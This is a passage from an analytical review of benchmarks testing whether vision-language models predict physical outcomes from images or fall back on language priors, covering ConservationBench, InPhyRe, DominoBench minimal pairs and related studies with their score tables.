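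A few pictures that Zhang and colleagues edited are more informative. One post showed a laptop with a crashed blue screen and the caption "Best laptop ever!" When the researchers changed "Best" to "Worst", the caption became a plain complaint, but GPT-4V and Claude 4 still called it sarcastic. The researchers also edited a drawing of people unwilling to work in factories so that everybody raised a hand to volunteer. This removed the sarcasm, but both models missed the change. These minimal pairs suggest that the models were responding to the general type of post, though there are too few to say how often this happens.

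*Visual Room 2.0* (Li, Zhang and Ding, 2025), a follow-up, has 350 items with six questions each, from naming what is visible to causal and social reasoning. Ten models did 8.0% better on the perception questions than on the rest. Since that figure combines causal and social questions, it doesn't show how well the models handled physical causes.

### Jokes that depend on physics

One way to tell whether a joke can test physics is to imagine changing a physical quantity in the picture and ask whether the joke would still work. The adapter joke would still partly work if VGA plugs were as small as Lightning plugs. GPT-4 could no longer have called the plug large, but the plug would still be outdated.

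Some visual jokes don't depend on physics at all. One cartoon in the study by Narad and colleagues shows a politician at a podium in a forest, with animals watching, and the caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." The joke is that "weasel" is both an animal and an insult for politicians, so nobody's weight, speed or position matters. Explaining it correctly takes some knowledge of English and politics, but no knowledge of how objects move.

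Ryan and colleagues discuss an *xkcd* comic in which a rocket is taking off and Santa Claus may be in its way. Knowing who Santa is and why he might be in the sky is a matter of convention, but the joke also depends on where the rocket is going. It wouldn't work if Santa were well to one side. GPT-4o identified both Santa and the rocket but described Santa as hijacking it. To get the joke right, a model has to extend the rocket's path and work out what lies on it, which is a simple physical prediction.

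Even here, a model could get a single answer right by guessing, since things in comics often crash. A better test would use two versions of the comic that differ only in whether Santa is in the way.

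## Whether the answer comes from the picture or from what is usually true

A model that answers a question about a picture can use what the picture shows. It can also use its language prior, the answer it would favour from the question's wording and what is usually true, regardless of the picture. For the balloon photograph, both give the same answer. Defenders of such answers often point out that the picture was new to the model. How much this supports their case depends on what was new about the picture.

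### Three kinds of novelty

A picture can be new to a model in three ways:

- The file is new: neither the picture nor any text about it was in the training data.
- The scene is new: the training data contained nothing much like it.
- The outcome is new: the rules that work for familiar scenes give the wrong answer.

A photograph taken this morning of helium balloons tied to a chair is a new file, but the web is full of similar scenes, and these balloons will rise if somebody cuts the strings, as balloons usually do. If the balloons are tied to a cello in a rowing boat, the scene is new as well, but they still rise when somebody cuts the strings. If each balloon has a 20-gram bolt taped to it and hangs from the ceiling, it falls when somebody cuts its string, because a helium balloon 30 centimetres across can lift only about 11 grams on top of its own rubber.

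A model that relies on its language prior can answer correctly about any number of new files and many new scenes, but it will usually get a new outcome wrong. Checking for contamination shows only that the file is new, so it does not rule out reliance on the prior.

### Where the adapter picture came from

OpenAI credits the picture of the phone adapter to a post on r/hmmm, a Reddit forum for odd images, but gives no date for the post. Gizmodo Australia identified the object as a hollow 6-gram cover, made by Elecom and shaped like a VGA plug, that slides over an ordinary Lightning cable. The site quoted a tweet about it from 21 April 2022. Fabbaloo's *Design of the Week* (2022), published on 2 May, called the tweet viral and reported that Elecom had apparently stopped making the cover. So the product was older than the tweet, though it isn't clear by how much.

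OpenAI says that the vast majority of GPT-4's training data dates from before September 2021 and that GPT-4V finished training in 2022. If the Reddit post was part of the wave of interest in spring 2022, the picture appeared after most of the data was collected but possibly before training ended. The picture may also be older, since nothing confirms that the tweet and the Reddit post show the same one. Either way, the seller's own photographs and descriptions could have been online before September 2021. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether the picture was in GPT-4's training data.

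Text explaining the oddity was available before the launch. Fabbaloo had reported that VGA cables are falling out of use, which is most of what GPT-4 needed to call the plug "outdated". But GPT-4 described the product as an adapter, while the shop listing that Gizmodo Australia quoted described it as an accessory that protects the cable. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 wasn't repeating the listing.

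OpenAI checked the exams it gave GPT-4 for questions that had been in the training data. It scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower score. It also left one collection of benchmarks out of its results because parts of that collection had accidentally got into the training data. It doesn't describe a similar check for the pictures it used as examples.

The Microsoft researchers who collected GPT-4V's answers in September 2023 chose their pictures more carefully. They wrote their own questions and tried to use images that either weren't online or dated from after April 2023, when GPT-4V's training had ended. This is a sensible way to find images the model hasn't seen, but a new photograph can still show an ordinary scene with an ordinary outcome.

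### Asking the question without the picture

The simplest way to test how much a model needs a picture is to remove it. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about pictures in 20 categories, without supplying the pictures or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time, sometimes in as much detail as a car's number plate. When the questions included the kind of extra instructions that testers often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call these descriptions mirages.

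They then ran four models on six standard benchmarks, three general and three medical, with and without the pictures or videos. They measured how much of its score each model kept:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}}.$$

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They kept 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with the highest percentages on the medical ones.

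This ratio makes the effect look somewhat bigger than it is, because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% with pictures and 60% without them on questions that have four options. Its mirage score is 75%. Random guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores leaves 35 points without pictures and 55 with them. The ratio is then 64%, which is still high for a test of vision.

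Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large benchmark of chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions it hadn't been trained on, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists, who had no such training, by more than 10% on average. With no X-rays to learn from, the model must have learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and answers go together.

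GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no picture and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention that the picture was missing. Testers often use the guessing version to find questions that don't need a picture, so they seem to miss some of them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that answers of this kind leave a recognisable trace in a model's activations, which might eventually allow a more direct check.

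A high score without pictures doesn't show that a model ignores pictures when it has them. A person can guess that an unseen banana is yellow and still notice when one is green. The models Asadi and colleagues tested scored higher with the pictures. None of the six benchmarks is about physical prediction.

Removing the picture would be almost useless as a test for the balloon question. "What would happen if the strings were cut?" could be about a puppet or a guitar, so a model needs the picture to know that the question is about balloons. It may need nothing else from the picture, as the caption-then-reason hypothesis suggests. To find out whether a model uses more than the names of the objects, a tester has to keep the picture but change it so that the usual answer is wrong.

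### Spreading coins and pouring water

Luo, Li and colleagues (ICML, 2026) did this on a large scale in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. Their benchmark, ConservationBench, draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget's studies of when children grasp conservation, the fact that a quantity can stay the same while its appearance changes. For example, water rises higher when poured into a narrower glass, but the amount of water stays the same.

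The researchers filmed 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same, and matched each with one in which it changes:

| Quantity | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Somebody spreads out one of two rows of coins | The person also adds a coin to that row |
| Length | Somebody moves one of two equal straws | The straw is extendable, and its length changes as it moves |
| Volume | Somebody pours liquid into a glass of another shape | The person leaves much of the liquid behind |
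| Size | Somebody reshapes a lump of playdough | The person keeps some of the playdough in their hand |

Both videos in a pair use the same objects and setting and come with the same question. For the coins, the question is whether the two rows have the same number of coins in the final image. The possible answers are that they have the same number, that the upper row has more, or that the lower row has more, so chance is 33.3%. The models received between 3 and 16 frames from each video, always including the first and the last. Luo and colleagues also varied how they chose the frames and worded the question, which made 60 versions of each of the 384 videos and 23,040 questions in all.

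The researchers tested 112 models, whose average accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%. Six people who answered a sample of 864 questions from the same frames got 98.35% right. The researchers excluded a seventh person for apparently not paying attention.

The most interesting result is not visible in the averages. The last column of the table below counts a pair only if the model got both videos right. The first two rows are calculations for comparison.

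| | Stays the same | Changes | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Always answering "the same" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| People | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 44% | 69% | 41% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 83% | 46% | 65% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 36% | 64% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 45% | 60% | 37% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96% | 2% | 49% | 2% |

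The small model in the last row ranks 20th out of 112 by average accuracy, although it almost never detects a change. If it were tested only on the videos where the quantity stays the same, it would seem to understand conservation about as well as people do.

Across all 112 models, the two halves of the test had a correlation of −0.51, so models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed. A simple calculation shows why this points to a default answer. Suppose a model pays no attention to the frames, answers "the same" with probability $b$, and otherwise picks one of the other two options at random. Its accuracy is then

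$$A_{\text{same}} = b, \qquad A_{\text{changed}} = \frac{1-b}{2}.$$

If models differed only in $b$, the correlation between their scores would be −1. If they differed mainly in how well they followed the events, it would be positive. A correlation of −0.51 suggests that differences in the default answer matter more than differences in how well models follow the events, but don't fully explain the variation in scores.

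The formula also shows which models used the frames. A model that ignored the frames and answered "the same" as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the unchanged videos would get about 3% of the changed ones right, while Gemini got 44%. Luo and colleagues count only three models as better than chance on complete pairs, because they set chance at 33.3% there too. Two independent guesses would both be right only 11% of the time, and 27 of the models beat that. The title of their paper is therefore too strong for the best models, which follow some of the changes, although they miss more than half and people miss hardly any.

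### What the models answer when there is nothing to see

To find out where the default came from, the researchers repeated the test on 62 models, first with blank white images and then with no images. With blank images, the models answered "the same" 71% to 86% of the time, depending on what they had answered with the real frames. With text alone, they gave that answer 68% to 74% of the time. The wording of the question and what the models had learned about coins and water were therefore enough to produce the usual answer.

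Luo and colleagues also say that models did worse on the unchanged videos with real frames, at about 60%, than with blank ones, at 85.7%. The 85.7% seems to be the share of "the same" answers that did not change when the frames were blank, rather than an accuracy, because both videos in a pair come with the same question and a model cannot tell them apart without the images. Still, the models chose "the same" more than 70% of the time with blank images however one groups the answers, so the real frames did make them less likely to say, correctly, that a quantity was unchanged. Perhaps a higher water level misled them, as it misleads young children.

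The obvious remedies didn't help much. More frames made no consistent difference. Asking models to describe the events before answering lowered accuracy on number and length and didn't significantly change it on volume and size. Larger models were no better on the unchanged videos and only somewhat better on the changed ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the one model the researchers examined internally, gave higher confidence to wrong answers of "the same" than to right answers that something had changed, so uncertainty doesn't explain why it wrongly answered "the same".

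In one experiment, the researchers gave 12 models a definition of conservation before each question. The models still got at least 87% of the changed videos wrong. But the definition was that quantities stay the same when their appearance changes, which could easily have led the models to the wrong answer.

Another experiment replaced the frames with written descriptions. Models still tended to answer "the same" for number and length, but for volume and size they switched to answering that the quantity had changed, and got only 1% to 4% of the videos where it hadn't changed right. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem lies in reasoning as well as in vision. The descriptions, which another model wrote, could also be at fault. Nobody could answer correctly from a description of the coins that doesn't mention the extra one. The result does show that the models' default answer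 depends on the wording, since descriptions of pouring and flattening seem to suggest change in a way that descriptions of moving coins don't.

ConservationBench has two limits as evidence about prediction. First, its frames come from videos of completed events, so it tests whether models can recognize what has happened rather than predict what will happen. In the coin task, for example, a model could count both rows in the last frame. Tests such as DominoBench, where nothing has moved yet, are closer to the balloon question. Second, the best models ConservationBench tested date from 2025, so its scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

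### Collisions that break the rules

A tester can also change the laws that the objects obey. In *InPhyRe Discovers*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) introduce a benchmark of computer-generated collisions between cubes, cylinders and spheres. Some of these collisions break the laws of mechanics. The model receives only the first frame and a question about a collision that hasn't happened yet, with four possible answers. InPhyRe therefore tests prediction, unlike ConservationBench.

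In one kind of scene, a moving object hits another of equal mass head-on and loses no energy to heat or damage. The first object's velocity afterwards should be

$$v_1' = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,v_1,$$

which is zero when the masses are equal, so it stops dead, as one billiard ball does when it hits another squarely. In the altered version it carries on at full speed. Other scenes have objects that speed up along a wall when they hit it, or red objects that pass through everything else. Because nobody could guess these laws, the model first gets a few worked examples from the same altered world, each with a video, a question and the correct answer.

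The 13 models with downloadable weights had trouble even with real physics. Without examples, they scored above 80% in only 6 of 39 combinations of model and scene. When an object bounces off a smooth wall, the wall pushes it directly away from the wall's surface, so its speed along the wall doesn't change. Eight of the 13 models got this right less than 8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores that low mean they kept choosing a particular wrong answer, perhaps because they had learned that things slow down when they hit walls. Many models could state the relevant laws correctly but didn't apply them.

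With three examples that obeyed real physics, several models rose to nearly 100%. Examples from the altered worlds helped less, and most models scored lower there than in the ordinary scenes. The commercial models, which received two examples, showed the contrast clearly:

| Scene | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Equal masses, real physics | 74% | 92% |
| Equal masses, but the first object carries on at full speed | 5% | 71% |
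| The same, but only for red objects | 7% | 16% |
| Red objects pass through others | 7% | 11% |
| Bounce off a wall, real physics | 93% | 99% |
| Bounce off a wall, but the object speeds up along it | 32% | 98% |

Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that commercial models fail in nearly all the altered scenes, but Gemini 2.0 Flash handled the strange wall almost perfectly. It did badly when the new rule applied only to red objects and the examples included both kinds of behaviour.

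A high score in an altered world doesn't show that a model learned the new law from the videos, either. The researchers kept the questions and answers in the examples but replaced the videos with frames from random, unrelated videos. In 86.8% of the combinations of model and scene, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Qwen2-VL, the most successful of the downloadable models, had scored above 90% in nearly all the altered worlds, and the swap changed its score by less than a point in every one. The written answers were evidently enough to produce its scores. If every example says that the object keeps its speed, a model can repeat that answer without having learned anything about collisions.

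The reverse experiment kept the videos but replaced the correct answers with random ones, which showed the models what format to use. Accuracy fell sharply for almost all the models, sometimes to near zero. This result is harder to interpret, because relying on the random answers would have lowered a model's accuracy even if it had learned something from the videos.

In some scenes, an object takes on the colour and shape of whatever it hits. When the question no longer named the object being hit, models had to find it in the picture, and 7 of the 13 lost more than 5 points. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 65% to 19%.

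InPhyRe can't settle whether models represent real physics. A model that understands very well how billiard balls behave might reasonably stick to what it knows after three odd videos, and it would then score badly. Sreekumar and Boddeti assume that people would adapt easily, which is plausible for a simple rule about red cubes but less obviously true for some of the other rules. One altered scene avoids this problem because it breaks no physical laws. In it, a large, light object hits a small, heavy one. If the small object is ten times as heavy, the formula gives the large object a velocity of about $-0.82\,v_1$, so it bounces back. The models are told in the question which object has more mass, yet almost all of them did considerably worse here than in the matching ordinary scene, apparently because they treated the larger object as the heavier one.

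### People have expectations too

When a picture is unclear, people make fewer mistakes if they rely on what is usually true, so doing this isn't a fault in itself. People do it all the time, though it sometimes misleads them. Gizmodo Australia's writer, for example, at first took the Elecom cover for a real VGA cable that somebody had converted to charge an iPhone.

Clear evidence should override an expectation. Suppose you expect, with odds of 9 to 1, that the amount of water stays the same when somebody pours it into another glass. Then you see frames in which a good part of the water stays behind, and these frames are 50 times more likely if the amount has changed than if it hasn't. The odds become 9 to 50, so the chance that the amount is the same is now only about 15%.

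The six people who took ConservationBench presumably had the same expectations about water and coins as everyone else, but they got 98% of the changed videos right. They saw only the frames the models saw, so the frames contained enough evidence to overturn the usual answer. The models mostly gave the usual answer anyway. Some may have missed the extra coin, and others may have seen it but given it too little weight. We can't tell which from the scores, but in both cases the answer came from what is usually true. So when one of these models correctly answers that an amount of water hasn't changed, that is weak evidence that it followed the pouring.

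## Whether predictions follow the quantity that decides the outcome

Some physical questions have no usual answer. Whether a small tower of wooden blocks stands or falls depends on distances that differ from one photograph to the next, so a language prior is little help. If a model predicts such outcomes well, and its prediction changes when the deciding quantity crosses the threshold between outcomes, it is doing more than repeating what usually happens.

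### GPT-4V and the block towers

In an early test of this kind, *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) showed five multimodal models 100 photographs of real towers of two to four coloured blocks. The models were GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and three small open ones. For each photograph, the researchers asked for the background colour, the colours of the blocks from top to bottom, and whether the tower was stable.

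A tower stands if, at every level, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the block below. With two equal blocks 10 centimetres wide, the upper one can stick out by almost 5 centimetres, so it stays put at 4 centimetres and falls at 6.

GPT-4V and Claude 3 named the blocks' colours well but judged stability only slightly better than chance, and only GPT-4V's lead over chance was statistically significant. Its odds of calling a tower stable were about 2.6 times as high for stable towers as for unstable ones. If half the towers were stable and GPT-4V called half of all the towers stable, it would have been right about 62% of the time. The 107 people who judged the same photographs averaged 65.6%, so the task was hard for them too. But GPT-4V's answers accounted for only about 7% of the variation in people's judgements, while the average human judgement accounted for about 35%.

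The models were given pictures of computer-generated block stacks and had to estimate how many blocks would fall if somebody removed one. GPT-4V's errors were about as large as people's, but so were those of Fuyu, a far smaller model. When the researchers asked how responsible one block was for the stability of the rest, every model except GPT-4V gave the same rating for every picture, so those ratings didn't depend on anything in the pictures. GPT-4V also gave a constant answer on another task, which showed two colliding balls and asked whether one would have gone through a gate if the other hadn't been there. It answered 100 on a scale of 0 to 100 every time.

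The study may understate what GPT-4V could do. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues collected some of its answers through ChatGPT and others through OpenAI's programming interface, where they limited each answer to one token, leaving no room for reasoning. They also think that poor basic vision explains part of the models' weakness. Since every tower was different, the scores don't show whether GPT-4V used the position of the blocks or something cruder, such as how tidy a tower looked. Minimal pairs, which are images that differ only in the feature being tested, are a better way to find out.

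### A seesaw and its twin

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026), the most thorough test with minimal pairs so far, tested 30 models on drawings of chain reactions. Each drawing is a side view on a grid, in which a person called A is about to push a ball. The push starts a chain of three to five mechanisms, such as ramps with ledges, pits, seesaws and rows of dominoes, and the model has to predict who dies. The prompt includes the rules, such as the strength of gravity, the density of wood and stone, and the speed the push gives the ball. A physics simulator computes the correct answer.

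The full benchmark has 854 drawings in 427 pairs. The two drawings in a pair, which Ferrara calls twins, differ in one measurement by one to three grid steps, and this difference reverses the fate of exactly one person. Ferrara threw out any pair in which a 10% change in friction altered somebody's fate, so the answers don't depend on small details of the simulation.

In one pair of drawings, a small wooden ball at the end of the chain drops into a bucket on the left arm of a seesaw. Spikes under that arm hang over a person, C, lying on the ground. A stone counterweight on the right arm holds the spikes up. The stone is 1.25 squares wide in one drawing and 1.50 in the other.

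To predict what happens to C, a solver has to compare turning effects, meaning weight times distance from the pivot. The ball has a radius of 0.5 squares and wood has a density of 0.6, so its mass is $0.6 \times \pi \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.47$. It comes to rest 4.35 squares from the pivot. With the narrower counterweight, the empty seesaw holds its left arm up with a turning effect of about 1.85, and

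$$0.47 \times 4.35 \approx 2.05 > 1.85,$$

so the left arm drops and the spikes kill C. In the twin, the counterweight has an extra strip of stone with a mass of about 0.31. The counterweight sits at the end of an arm three squares long, so this strip is at least 1.6 squares from the pivot and adds 0.5 or more to the 1.85. The ball can't overcome that, and C survives.

Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 got both drawings wrong. It predicted that C would survive with the narrower counterweight and die with the wider one. When Ferrara supplied the calculation, it got both right.

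Ferrara posed each question with up to four levels of help, each time in a new conversation:

- Unaided: the model gets the drawing, the rules and the question.
- Reminder: the prompt also tells the model to consider quantities that could change the outcome.
- Pointer: the prompt adds where the outcome is decided, for example by telling the model to consider whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight.
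- Calculation: the prompt adds the method and the numbers it needs, such as the 0.47, 4.35 and 1.85 above. The model still has to do the arithmetic and follow the rest of the chain.

### Why the same answer twice scores 50%

As in ConservationBench, a model can get half the answers right even if its answers don't depend on what changed. C dies in one twin and survives in the other. If a model predicts the same fate for C in both twins, it scores 50% on C but 0% on pairs, because it gets one twin in every pair wrong.

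A score above 50% therefore tells us something about how often a model's answer follows the change. Let $p_{\text{right}}$ be the share of pairs in which the model is right about the deciding person (the one whose fate differs) in both twins, $p_{\text{same}}$ the share in which it gives that person the same fate twice, and $p_{\text{swapped}}$ the share in which it gets both the wrong way round. Its accuracy on that person is

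$$A = p_{\text{right}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{same}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{swapped}}).$$

For example, if a model scores 75%, the number of pairs it gets right about this person minus the number it gets backwards must equal half of all pairs.

Pairs also make it harder to answer correctly from a question's wording alone. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can answer questions in PhysBench, an older benchmark of about 10,000 items, without watching the videos, by using shortcuts in the wording. In DominoBench, unaided models get the same text with both twins in a pair, so they can tell the twins apart only from the drawings.

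### Scores with and without the calculation

These results cover the full benchmark of 854 drawings. A model gets a whole pair right only if it correctly predicts every person's fate in both drawings, including the fates that don't change.

| | Deciding person, unaided | Deciding person, with calculation | Whole pairs, unaided | Whole pairs, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for both twins | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
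| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57% | 86% | 15% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (open) | 51% | 76% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 47% | 54% | 4% | 8% |

The four Claude models that took the full benchmark gave identical answers to both twins in 50% to 69% of pairs. Models in ConservationBench similarly gave the same answer whether or not a quantity had changed. The Claude models did far better on the people whose fate stayed the same, scoring 85% to 90%, so they can follow much of a chain reaction and still miss the change that decides the outcome.

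These Claude models were also too confident. Ferrara asked for a probability of death for each person. In 63% to 76% of the drawings, they gave the deciding person a probability of at least 80% or at most 20%. Those predictions were right only 59% to 63% of the time. With the calculation, their confident predictions were right 83% to 90% of the time.

Ferrara concludes that no model predicts these scenes reliably without help. This is clearly true, since even the best models get only about 40% of pairs completely right. Ferrara also concludes that the failure is quantitative, in that even the best models don't find the deciding quantity themselves, though they can use it once somebody supplies it. This fits Claude Opus 5.5 better than GPT-6 Astra, which gains only five points on the deciding person when it is given the calculation.

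### Whether the models misread the drawing

To test whether the models err because they misread the drawings, Ferrara replaced the drawings with text that gave every object's exact coordinates. The comparison covers three Claude models at every level of help, with drawings and with text. It uses only 124 of the full benchmark's drawings, so the scores differ slightly from those above. The table shows the models' accuracy on the deciding person.

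| | Unaided | Reminder | Pointer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, drawing | 59% | 60% | 65% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, text | 64% | 60% | 68% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, drawing | 58% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, text | 60% | 66% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, drawing | 57% | 59% | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, text | 60% | 53% | 61% | 79% |

Giving the models exact coordinates raised their unaided accuracy by only two to five points. When Ferrara ran Claude Opus 5.5 a second time on the same drawings with the same settings, its unaided score went from 59% to 67%, so gains this small could easily be chance. Misreading the drawing therefore explains little of these models' error. But the coordinate text is also hard to use, because it runs to several thousand characters and a model has to work out from lists of numbers which object will hit which.

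The pointer helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 15 points when it saw the drawings, and helped the others less. All three improved a lot with the calculation. This supports Ferrara's view that the Claude models often can't work out the right number from the right place in the drawing.

Ferrara tested Google's Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 only on the smaller set. Without help, Gemini 4 Argon was right about the deciding person 71% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 69%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 70% on the same drawings. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both had whole-pair scores of 34%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24%. Ferrara didn't test any of these models with text on this set, so it is less clear what limits the models that do best unaided.

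### Some models do find the number

Breaking the results down by mechanism gives a different picture of GPT-6 Astra. These scores are for the deciding person on the full benchmark, with the unaided score first and the score with the calculation second:

| Mechanism | What decides the outcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Where a ball lands after it flies off a drop | 82% → 98% | 85% → 98% |
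| Pit | Whether a ball clears a gap | 70% → 93% | 78% → 93% |
| Jump | Whether a ball gets past a wall, and where it lands | 70% → 72% | 93% → 72% |
| Recess | Which way a notch in a rolling ball faces | 57% → 94% | 91% → 94% |
| Seesaw | Whether the ball outweighs the other side | 61% → 99% | 66% → 98% |
| Pendulum | How far a struck weight swings | 51% → 68% | 65% → 55% |
| Dominoes | Whether a falling domino reaches the next one, or a person | 49% → 78% | 49% → 62% |

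The recess is the most revealing. A person stands in a cage sunk into the floor, with only their head sticking out. A ball with a notch cut out of it rolls over them, and they survive only if the notch faces almost straight down at that moment. The notch starts at the top. When a ball of radius $r$ has travelled a distance $S$, the notch has turned through

$$360^\circ \times \frac{S}{2\pi r}.$$

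If the ball has a radius of 1.2 squares, moving the cage by one grid step of 0.25 squares changes this angle by about 12 degrees. It is hard to think of a heuristic that gets both twins right without tracking the ball's rotation. GPT-6 Astra scored 91% on this mechanism without help, so its answers must usually follow the quantity that decides the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57%.

This is strong evidence that at least one current model can sometimes find and use the right quantity without help, so Ferrara's claim that the strongest models don't produce the deciding quantity on their own is too broad. The evidence doesn't show whether the model calculates the angle in words or represents the rotation internally in some other way.

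The calculation in the hint lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 93% to 72% on the jump and from 65% to 55% on the pendulum. In both, the method has several cases to choose between. For the jump, a solver has to work out whether the ball clears the wall or hits it before working out what happens next. Ferrara notes that the Claude models often get such calculations wrong. GPT-6 Astra may have had a better method of its own, which the hint replaced. Its small overall gain combines large improvements on some mechanisms with large losses on others.

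### Calculation or intuitive physics

Twins that sit close to a tipping point may test precise calculation more than intuitive physics. In the seesaw example, the stone counterweight pulls the right arm down with a turning effect of about 3.7, while the wooden plank, bucket and spikes pull the other way with about 1.85. The difference, also about 1.85, holds the left arm up, and an unaided model has to estimate it from the drawing. The ball's turning effect exceeds this difference by only 0.2. A model that underestimated the pull of the wood by slightly more than 10% would therefore predict the wrong outcome, even if it understood how seesaws work.

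The calculation also supplies speeds, which nobody can see in a still picture. A solver can often derive them from the rules, but it takes some care. In the seesaw scene, the first ball starts at 1.5 squares per second and rolls down a slope 2.25 squares high. Part of its energy goes into spinning, so for a solid disc the speed at the bottom is

$$v = \sqrt{1.5^2 + \tfrac{4}{3} \times 9.81 \times 2.25} \approx 5.6 \text{ squares per second}.$$

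The formula for an object that slides without friction would give 6.8, which is about 21% too fast and could easily lead to a prediction that a ball ends up on the wrong side of a pit. When a model improves after being given both the speed and the method, we can't tell which it was missing. Ferrara acknowledges this and didn't measure how well unaided models estimate the speeds.

Peng and colleagues' video benchmark separates questions about events, such as whether a ball will stop, from questions about scale, such as whether it will stop just before a mark or exactly on it. A model could be good at the first kind and bad at the second. DominoBench's questions are about events, but near a tipping point, predicting the event requires getting the scale right. Peng and colleagues also test whether models recognise when a video doesn't contain enough information to determine something, such as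 how much friction a surface has. For a photograph of a real seesaw, the best answer might be that the balance is too close to judge.

The dominoes suggest that DominoBench tests more than arithmetic. In most cases, a falling domino reaches the next one if the gap is shorter than the domino is tall. Predicting this means comparing two lengths on a grid, with no speeds and hardly any calculation. Yet every Claude and GPT model on the full benchmark scored between 49% and 55% without help. With the calculation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 95%. So these models miss a simple deciding quantity as well as difficult ones. A good way to tell whether a model is imprecise or ignores the deciding quantity would be to make the difference between twins larger. If it has a rough sense of the physics, its score should rise quickly as a counterweight goes from slightly too heavy to enormous, whereas a score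 that stays near 50% would mean it isn't using the weight at all.

DominoBench has no human baseline, so its scores can't show that models do worse than people. People who only glanced at a drawing might also do badly, because a noisy mental simulation of the kind Battaglia and colleagues proposed would often predict the same outcome for both twins. People with a pencil and plenty of time would probably do much better, so the models' scores should be compared with those of both groups.

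### Simple drawings and real scenes

DominoBench's flat drawings look nothing like photographs, which might put models at a disadvantage. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The benchmark covers balance, levers and inertia, using both recordings of real objects and simple simulations. For questions about an object's centre of mass, the researchers matched real scenes with simulated ones. GPT-5 got 70% right on the real scenes but 35% on the simulated ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 50% to 32.5%. Several open models did equally well or slightly better on the simulations. Mak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models learned from web images, which look more like the real scenes.

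The style of the drawings can't be the main problem for the Claude models in DominoBench, because they did almost as badly when given coordinates instead of a drawing. The style could matter more for other models.

PhysicsMind also shows that models can do fairly well on questions about quantities when the scene is short. GPT-5 answered 76% of the lever questions correctly, but this is a rough estimate because there were only 42 of them. The weights are labeled in the scenes, so the model has to read the labels and account for the distances. The errors were often basic. Some models misread a label, and others compared the weights of two objects without checking that both were on the lever.

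### Choosing what to measure

A person who understands a scene should also know when they need more information. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do, using simple experiments. In one, a block gets a fixed push, and the model must predict whether the block will slide past a mark. The model first sees the result of one measurement, and can then answer or pay for another.

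A block of mass $m$ that receives a push with impulse $J$ slides a distance

$$d = \frac{J^2}{2\mu g m^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $J$ is 2 newton-seconds, the mark is half a metre away, and the block weighs either 1 or 1.5 kilograms. If the first measurement shows that $\mu$ is 0.1, the block slides about 2 metres or 0.9 metres. It passes the mark either way, so there is no need to weigh it. If $\mu$ is 0.3, it slides about 0.7 metres or 0.3 metres, and the model needs to know the mass.

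The researchers built 288 pairs of pictures like this, in which the question stays the same but the measurement differs, changing what the model should do next. When they answered without reasoning first, six open models chose the same action for both pictures in at least 95% of pairs. When allowed to reason briefly, they changed their choice more often, but mostly incorrectly, and the best model got both choices right in 5.9% of pairs. A model that always chose to answer immediately would get half the individual choices right but no complete pairs, for the same reason as in DominoBench.

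These results resemble the missed changes in DominoBench, but they are weaker evidence. Saha and colleagues had planned to require 75% accuracy on a control task in which the model got all the physical properties as numbers. The best model scored only about 50%, and some models also had trouble reading the ruler in the picture. The researchers therefore can't separate bad choices of measurement from general weakness at physics and reading. They also didn't test the leading commercial models.

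### Near-perfect scores on easy questions

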